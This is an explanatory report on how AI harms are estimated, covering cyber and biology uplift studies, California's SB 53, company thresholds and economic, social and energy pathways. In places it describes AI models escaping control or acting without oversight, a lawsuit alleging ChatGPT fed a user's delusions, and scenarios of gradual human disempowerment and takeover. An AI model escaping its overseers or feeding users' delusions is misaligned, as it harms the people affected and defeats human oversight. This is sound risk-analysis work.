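AI could raise any of the four factors, and the increases multiply. If it raised each of them by half (an invented figure), losses would be about five times as high, at roughly $520 million. To estimate the real changes, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Because this took so much of the experts' time, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts for the other eight types of attack. For ransomware, where both groups answered, the human experts' estimate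 of the increase could be more than ten times the imaginary experts' estimate. With the AI systems of late 2025, the imaginary experts' answers implied yearly losses of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The researchers counted only economic losses, although an attack on a hospital or a power station can kill people. They also favoured types of attack that have been common in the past, and a new type has no past attackers or attempts for the method to multiply. These omissions lower the estimates. But the researchers also left out any response by defenders and assumed that attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards, which raises the estimates.

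The same multiplication can cover cybercrime as a whole. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes direct losses, the cost of responding and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year, about 73% of it from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. This assumes that AI does nothing for defenders. If AI defences prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, so the total is much less certain than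 its precision implies.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which can include defences as variables and give the probability that a threat crosses a set limit rather than an average loss.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure some uplift directly by giving AI to one group of people and not to another. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters turned off.

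The main endpoint was finishing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

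This is good evidence against a very large effect, but only for novices using the AI models of mid-2025. Experts, or people using the stronger models released since, might gain more. The trial also measured something far short of harm, since the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the tasks did not include obtaining or releasing a dangerous pathogen. Because the number of participants was fixed, the trial could not show whether AI would lead more people to try.

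Anterola and colleagues tried to extend their calculation to biological weapons but stopped before estimating deaths. They split an attack into six stages and found that most tests of AI measure planning and laboratory knowledge. There are no agreed tests for the stages that turn a pathogen into a weapon and deliver it, although those stages could have the worst consequences.

### Reported incidents

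Incident databases, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, collect reports of harms involving AI. The specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about biases in what gets reported, including developers' tendency to publicise successes and not failures. Reports often leave out which AI tools people used, and it is hard to decide how much of a harm to attribute to AI. The main databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

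Reported harm can be much smaller than actual harm. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with total losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. Part of the gap exists because the estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Incident counts, such as the registry that Orben and Matias proposed, also miss harms that nobody recognises.

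Past incidents are little help in estimating disasters that have never happened. *Threat Modeling*, a list of reports by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the example of a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far.

### How the question shapes the answer

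The experts in the ransomware study answered narrow questions, such as how likely a certain kind of gang was to complete one step of an attack using a certain AI system. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about the SaferAI work, suspected that describing the AI system to experts and asking them for the total yearly risk would be more accurate. A broad question lets experts account for routes to harm that the modellers had not listed. But nobody else can tell which routes they considered, so it is harder to find out why two experts disagree.

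GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another without help. It asked for the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and for the total damage expected in a year. These measures can give very different impressions. A year with 20 worms that each caused $1 billion in damage would not count toward the first measure, but would add $20 billion to the second.

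Respondents also answered both questions on the assumption that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite attack software, and that this ability was widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are not forecasts that AI will have that ability. The GovAI survey was a pilot conducted in 2025, before Mythos Preview came out.

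Surveys of AI researchers often ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Someone who expects AI to cause a million deaths, but neither of these outcomes, could honestly answer zero.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Laws and company policies determine which of these estimates developers have to make. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the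 model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft set the number of victims at more than 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

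The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up from many small events. If criminals used AI to cheat 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the losses would reach $2 billion, though no single fraud would come near the threshold. Similar wording would also exclude lead's 3.5 million deaths a year. The condition about human oversight also narrows what counts. Helping a person commit a crime counts only if the crime involves one of the listed weapons, so a ransomware gang that uses AI but directs its own attacks appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Anterola and colleagues compare their $67.9 billion with the law's $1 billion, but they call this a comparison of scale because their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

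The law also excludes risks from information that people can easily get elsewhere and from lawful federal activity. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the law does not focus on bias, misinformation or privacy. The legislature said it aimed to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. A state department must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

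From January 2027, California will publish yearly totals of the "critical safety incidents" that developers report to it. Most of these must involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the count could be low even if there is a lot of smaller harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers a wider range of harms. Developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are also expected to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports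 that early drafts also listed infringement of fundamental rights. Its absence from the final list makes it easier for developers to overlook, but the short list also makes it easier for regulators to compare how developers handle the same risks.

Companies' own thresholds are narrower. When they plan for cyberattacks, companies typically start from the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body. Anterola and colleagues compare the policies of three companies as they stood in April 2026. In simplified form, these are the lowest levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards:

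| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
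| OpenAI | Helps novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, so the company needs to estimate how many people would misuse a model and what damage they would do. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, so a model could cross them without crossing Google DeepMind's.

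Estimates of AI harm also depend on the baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps someone create a biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used the latest models from other companies as the baseline, each new model might seem to add almost no risk, even as the combined risk from all of them grew.

Even the narrow wording is difficult to apply. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold for biological weapons. It also said that "many models already" gave the significant help described in its higher threshold, if that threshold was read literally, and that it would probably rewrite the policy. The three companies also track whether AI can automate AI research, which could make many other risks worse. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring this automation by the speed of AI progress, because that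 measure is not tied to any one harm.

### Adapting the reactor method

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method reactor engineers use, does not carry over directly to AI, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) still traces chains of events but changes how assessors find and score them. Assessors work through a checklist of what an AI system can do, which subjects it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do and which parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from well-known dangers. They trace pathways forwards from a feature of the system to a harm, and backwards from a harm to the features that could lead to it.

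Assessors then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, because there are too few past failures to support precise probabilities. A workbook combines the bands into a report card, and the assessors record their evidence and assumptions. The method includes indirect harm to society, so its scope is far wider than that of the cyber models. But assessors choose the bands by judgement, so two careful teams could put the same pathway in different bands.

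Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, from September 2026, lists what AI risk models still lack. It deals only with catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leaves job losses and bias aside. Several of its complaints apply to the cyber models:

- **Change over time.** Most models describe one attack on defenders who do not react. Real attacks can last for weeks, and both sides adapt.
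- **Links between steps.** Ten factors have 45 possible pairs, and most models treat every pair as independent. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The reactor study had a similar problem with its control rods.
- **A baseline without AI.** As more criminals use AI, researchers will find it harder to observe what crime would look like without it.
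- **Tests that resemble real use.** A test score can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often people will use it to do harm.

The main problem is that nobody can check the forecasts against events. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in the AI models have not happened. The paper suggests checking parts of a model separately, and building several models on different assumptions to see where they agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the models relied on the same experts or data, as the large estimates of deaths from lead did.

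### The case for narrow estimates

A narrow estimate gives critics specific assumptions to dispute. Murray and colleagues published their figures partly so that experts could identify where they disagree. Someone who thinks 20 gangs, not 10, attack small companies can change that number and see the estimated losses double. An argument about whether AI is "harmful to society" would be much harder to settle.

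Narrow measures also make companies easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. No model released before 2026 had done so. Two models released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. OpenAI's policy classed GPT-5.5 as high-risk, while Anthropic's policy required nothing formal for Mythos Preview, the more capable model, because the policy had no cyber threshold. A shared test would have treated both models the same way, and it does not depend on the $67.9 billion estimate being right.

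Enforcement also needs clear limits. A court can count the deaths in one incident more easily than it can decide how much AI contributed to a national rise in fraud. But SB 53 currently penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for crossing a limit that applies to everyone.

An incomplete estimate can justify action. The US government's 1985 limit on lead in petrol passed its cost-benefit test even without counting the benefits of lower blood pressure. Similarly, even if defenders prevented all the added harm from common cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues' estimate would still be about $18 billion a year, far above their $1 billion benchmark.

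An incomplete estimate of harm is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Jackson and colleagues point out that a low estimate may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but that deciding whether a model stays below a limit may require a cautious upper estimate. If a company calculates $500 million in expected losses from nine types of attack, it has not shown that its model stays under a $1 billion limit, because other types of attack could add more than $500 million.

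## Which social and economic pathways do AI estimates leave out?

Misuse models and catastrophe laws concentrate on sudden harm from criminals or from systems that escape control. AI also affects people through their jobs, education, friendships, electricity supply and the price of what they buy. In each of these areas public debate tends to rely on one kind of number, which leaves out at least one indirect pathway:

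| Area | Usual number | Pathway outside it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Jobs lost | Young people miss the jobs in which they would have learned a trade | Partly measured |
| Skill (students) | Results with AI's help | Weaker results once the help is gone | Measured |
| Skill (clinicians) | Results with AI's help | Weaker results once the help is gone | Partly measured |
| Mental health | Share of users in distress | Harm to friends, families and non-users | Conjectural |
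| Energy | Electricity per query | Cheaper queries lead to more of them | Partly measured |
| Energy | Electricity per query | AI changes what the economy produces | Conjectural |
| Markets | What AI companies spend | Dearer phones for people who may never use AI | Partly measured |
| Markets | What AI companies borrow | Losses spread to other borrowers and workers | Conjectural |

A pathway is "measured" if researchers have compared people who were exposed with similar people who were not, and estimated the difference. It is "partly measured" if they have done this for only some of its links, or could not separate AI from other causes. It is "conjectural" if it rests on argument or on single cases.

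### Young people whom companies did not hire

Counts of lost jobs show little harm so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment in this sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than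 to help them do the tasks.

Part of the rise in this figure comes from a change of method. In 2025 the same researchers reported a headline decline of 13%, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at each company. Their current, simpler measure would have given 15% for the same month. The gap has therefore widened by four percentage points, and the change of method accounts for the other two points of the rise.

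In *Generative AI*, a study for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) also found that hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% lower in March 2026 than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% lower in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The magazine's headline figure of 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year is not a count of lost jobs, because young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in exposed occupations and 6% elsewhere. If a company of 100 people used to hire 20 and lose 20 a year, and now hires 15 and loses 15, it still employs 100. Total employment at French firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

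A count of jobs also leaves out what the people who missed out would have learned. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, notes that first jobs teach skills, build contacts and help people find work that suits them, and that entering the labour market when demand is weak can lower earnings for years. Reduced hiring also shrinks an occupation slowly. Suppose people spend 5 years as juniors and 30 as experienced workers, and employers permanently cut junior hiring by a fifth. After 5 years the occupation has shrunk by only 3%, and the number of experienced workers has not fallen. After 35 years the occupation has shrunk by 20%.

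Whether that would be a harm depends on what AI can do by then. If employers still need experienced people, they will have trained too few. If AI also does the experienced workers' jobs, there will be no shortage, but job losses will extend far beyond young workers. Genre and Parpais, also of the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that the firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

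The strongest objection is that AI may not have caused the fall in hiring. The Statistics Canada paper *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment had generally grown whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

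Remote work could be another cause, because many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, where it is harder to train beginners. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking economies. When they separated the two influences, the effect of remote work held up and the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* in the trade magazine HRD. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar check using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work and found that the gap persisted.

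Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. They call their results descriptive rather than causal. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. It finds that adopters cut back on junior workers, but firms that choose to adopt AI may differ in other ways that affect hiring.

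Hiring of young people appears to have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and France, but how much AI contributed is unsettled. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, similarly concludes that AI's total effect on employment is unsettled, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Nobody has yet measured the skills that this generation failed to gain.

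### Skill that depends on the machine

Tests of AI at work or in school usually measure how well people do while using it. To see what people can do without it, researchers have to take the AI away.

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Then all of them took an exam without AI:

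| Practised with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Both chatbots seemed to help if judged only by practice scores. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. Because the researchers assigned classes at random, the experiment is good evidence that relying on AI can weaken learning, though it covered only a few lessons. It is equally good evidence that the harm depends on the product's design, since the hints removed nearly all of it.

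In trials reported in 2026, the effects of AI tutors also varied with how schools used them. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's own tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy, an online learning service, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils made small gains, but adding an AI tutor seemed to make little difference because they seldom used it.

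In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. A teacher who leads a class through exercises and a student alone with a chatbot the night before a deadline use the same technology in different ways, so an estimate that multiplied the number of users by one average effect would be wrong for both.

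The best-known study of clinicians is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

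The study was not a randomised trial, and it covered only the three months before and the three months after the change. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors' fatigue could explain some of the drop.

AI also helps doctors find more adenomas while they are using it. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials and found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without, a gain of 8.1 points. If the 6-point Polish loss is real and applies elsewhere, patients as a group are still better off as long as doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations (6 ÷ (6 + 8.1)). This threshold is only a rough guide because the loss was measured at four centres and the gain at others. Patients lose out if their clinic has no AI or its software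 is down.

None of these studies covers people who never learn a skill because they had AI from the start. The Polish doctors had years of practice before they used AI. A trainee who has always had the software has no earlier score without it, so researchers would need a comparison group trained without AI. Such groups will become harder to find.

### Chatbots and the people around their users

Company figures on mental health count users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

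These numbers have no baseline. In a US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide during 2023, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. The 0.15% would be the same whether the chatbot had made them worse, helped them or done neither, so it can't serve as an estimate of harm.

OpenAI's estimate also covers only users. *How Many People Are Exposed to Suicide? Not Six* (Cerel et al., 2019) estimated that each suicide in the United States leaves about 135 people who knew the person, and the closest of them can suffer for years. If chatbots cause or prevent some suicides, most of the people harmed or helped will be missing from the estimate. In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's delusions before he killed her and then himself.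 The estimate could have counted the son but not his mother. A single allegation illustrates a possible pathway but cannot establish how often it occurs.

A less dramatic pathway is a spillover like those from social media, because when a user spends less time with a friend, the friend loses that time too. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* is stronger evidence because its participants gave up chatbots as part of an experiment. Other people presumably gained company as a result, but both outcomes in the title are for the participants who quit.

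Other experiments point to benefits. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. A user who feels better may be easier to live with, and relatives supporting someone through a long depression may welcome the help. Nobody has followed the friends and families of chatbot users to find out whether the benefits to them outweigh the harms. Researchers could do so by giving chatbots to randomly chosen people and surveying the people they live with.

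### Energy beyond the query

The electricity used by a single text request is a poor guide to AI's total consumption. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a microwave oven uses in a second. The figure includes cooling and idle machines but not the training of the model. At that rate, a billion people sending 10 requests a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 400 times as much. Data centres do much besides answering text requests, and AI is now also used to make video and to run agents that may call a model hundreds of times for one task.

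Google also said the energy per request had fallen 33-fold in a year. This should reduce consumption, but it also makes each request cheaper, and people tend to use more of what becomes cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose a service answers a billion requests at 1 watt-hour each, and engineers halve the energy per request. With unchanged use, consumption would fall from 1 gigawatt-hour to 0.5. If lower prices lead people to make 1.5 billion requests, it falls only to 0.75, a rebound of 50%. If they make 3 billion, it rises to 1.5, a rebound of 200%.

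*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment funded by the German research ministry, treats rebound as one of several ways AI's environmental harm can grow. It reports that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable power, and that Microsoft attributed much of a 29% rise in its emissions since 2020 to building AI infrastructure. It also cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data-centre capacity will roughly triple between 2023 and 2030, with AI accounting for about 70% of it.

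This growth is consistent with a large rebound but doesn't establish one. Demand might have grown nearly as fast without the efficiency gains, because the models also became more useful. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how many requests people would have made without those gains, and companies publish too little information to determine that. Schön and colleagues say that the speed of development and corporate secrecy limit how precisely anyone can quantify these harms.

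They define systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from AI's use throughout the economy, not from the resources AI consumes. Another example is path dependency, in which early choices are hard to reverse. A gas plant built to supply a data centre may run for decades, even if the data centre closes. Their evidence comes from a literature review and six interviews, two for each of three case studies. They present the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence that the problems are common.

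One of the case studies is oil and gas. If AI made drilling so much cheaper that people burned 1% more oil, carbon dioxide emissions would rise by about 160 million tonnes a year, because the world uses about 100 million barrels a day and burning each one releases about 0.43 tonnes. For comparison, the IEA estimated that generating electricity for all the world's data centres releases about 180 million tonnes a year. But the 1% is hypothetical, and nobody has shown what the true figure is or even that it is above zero.

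AI might also reduce emissions by finding leaks, running heating systems better or balancing power grids. The IEA calculated that if companies widely adopted existing AI applications, they could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions, several times what data centres are likely to emit. It added that nothing currently ensures such adoption and that rebound effects could undo part of the gain. The 5% and the extra oil both come from scenarios, so neither should be added to a total as an observed amount. Schön and colleagues focus on risks and accept that their assessment may at times look pessimistic about technology. Their work helps identify what estimates leave out, but it can't show whether AI's net effect on emissions is harmful.

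### Memory chips and the price of a phone

Companies that build data centres pay for their own chips, and accounts of what AI costs usually stop there. But their demand also raises the price that everybody else pays, much as demand for corn ethanol raised the price of food. The scarcity of memory chips in 2026 shows how this works:

1. AI servers need large amounts of memory. Long-term agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC.
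2. New chip factories take years to build, so manufacturers can't quickly make up the difference, and prices rise.
3. Phone makers pay more for each chip. The increase matters most for cheap phones, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.
4. Phone makers raise prices, or stop making their cheapest models.

IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC also forecast that manufacturers would ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, about two thirds fewer than the 533 million in 2025.

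The rise in the average price overstates how much individual phones' prices have risen. Suppose half of all phones cost $150 and half cost $600, for an average of $375. If 60% of the cheap phones disappear and the remaining phones' prices stay the same, the average rises by 26%, to about $471. No phone costs more, but people who could afford only the cheap ones are harmed because they have lost most of their choice.

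The 353 million missing phones also won't leave 353 million people without a phone. Manufacturers shipped roughly 1.25 billion smartphones in 2025, so a 14% fall means about 175 million fewer in 2026, and a further fall is expected in 2027. Many of the other buyers will presumably pay more than $200, and some will keep an old phone or buy a used one.

Much of the extra money that buyers pay goes to other people, so it isn't a loss to the world as a whole. If a phone rises from $150 to $190 and someone still buys it, the buyer loses $40, and chip makers and others in the supply chain gain much of it. Someone who valued the phone at $170 and now goes without loses the $20 of benefit they would have had at the old price, and nobody gains it. An economist adding up losses to the world would count mainly the second person's loss. An estimate concerned with poverty should count both, since the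 money goes from people who buy cheap phones to the owners of chip companies.

The evidence for the first steps is good, because the scarcity and the price increases have already happened. The size of the effect in 2027 is a forecast, and it could be too pessimistic for the same reason the first ethanol estimate probably was, which is that high prices encourage producers to expand. Memory makers have often built so many factories in good years that prices later collapsed. Tariffs and exchange rates can also raise phone prices, so AI is probably not responsible for all of the change. The effects on people who go without a phone, for instance in countries where people use phones for banking, are still conjecture.

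### Borrowing for AI

AI companies and their suppliers are also spending borrowed money. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

The figure measures exposure, not harm. Harm would follow if AI earned much less than investors expect. Companies might then fail to repay their loans, share prices would fall, and banks and pension funds that had never chosen to bet on AI would lose money. If banks responded by lending less, firms with no connection to AI might cut jobs. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses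 the money to buy its chips, so trouble at one firm quickly reaches the other. Opaque financing makes it hard for lenders to tell how much they could lose.

The Bank said that share prices still looked "stretched" by some measures, despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the expected profits, but it did not forecast a crash. The largest cloud companies earn a great deal from their other businesses and could absorb losses that would bankrupt a smaller borrower. The railway and internet booms also left useful things behind, even though many investors lost money.

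Financial harm from AI debt is also less likely if AI replaces many workers. AI is most likely to earn enough to repay the money borrowed to build it if it does much of the work that people are now paid to do. If it disappoints, more of those people will probably keep their jobs, unless a financial crisis puts them out of work. Adding the worst forecast for employment to the worst forecast for debt would therefore combine harms that are unlikely to happen together.

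## Which routes to catastrophe do AI risk models leave out?

Some harms from AI can make each other more likely, though mass job losses and a collapse of AI debt are unlikely to happen together. Most AI risk models can't represent these interactions because they follow one attacker through one event and count one kind of damage. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, for example, follows a gang through an attack on a company and counts the money lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts six catastrophic risks by how they unfold. A chain of probabilities can describe the direct path to harm when one person uses AI to build a biological weapon, but a gradual loss of human control would involve many actors and no single chain of events.

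Four kinds of pathway fit the usual models badly: people slowly losing influence over their institutions, harms that weaken defences against other harms, failures that many institutions share because they use similar AI, and AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. The evidence for these pathways is very uneven.

### People slowly losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

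1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Economies and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
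5. Each of these systems affects the others. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to shape laws, for instance.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to steer them back, or even to secure what they need to live.

The second step is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. These governments need less from their citizens and often give them less say. The comparison only partly supports the argument, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

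*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes how economic competition could lead to catastrophe. In its story, companies automate their management because competitors do, and automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they are faster. Eventually a group of them can supply all its own needs, and serving people no longer affects its profits. No company intends harm, and none is clearly to blame. Critch and Russell wrote the story partly because most research on large-scale AI risk had assumed a single misaligned system.

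*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, an abrupt and enormous event such as a superintelligent system destroying humanity, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040, after years of fake content, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments that nobody trusts can't organise a response. A cyber risk model could include the attack, but it would take the condition of society as given. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't need a trigger, and people might stay prosperous while it happened.

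Slow change is easy to miss because no single year looks alarming. If officials handed AI 5% of their remaining decisions each year, after 20 years they would be making only about 36% of the decisions they started with. They could still have influence over the decisions they delegated, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and notes that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to that outcome.

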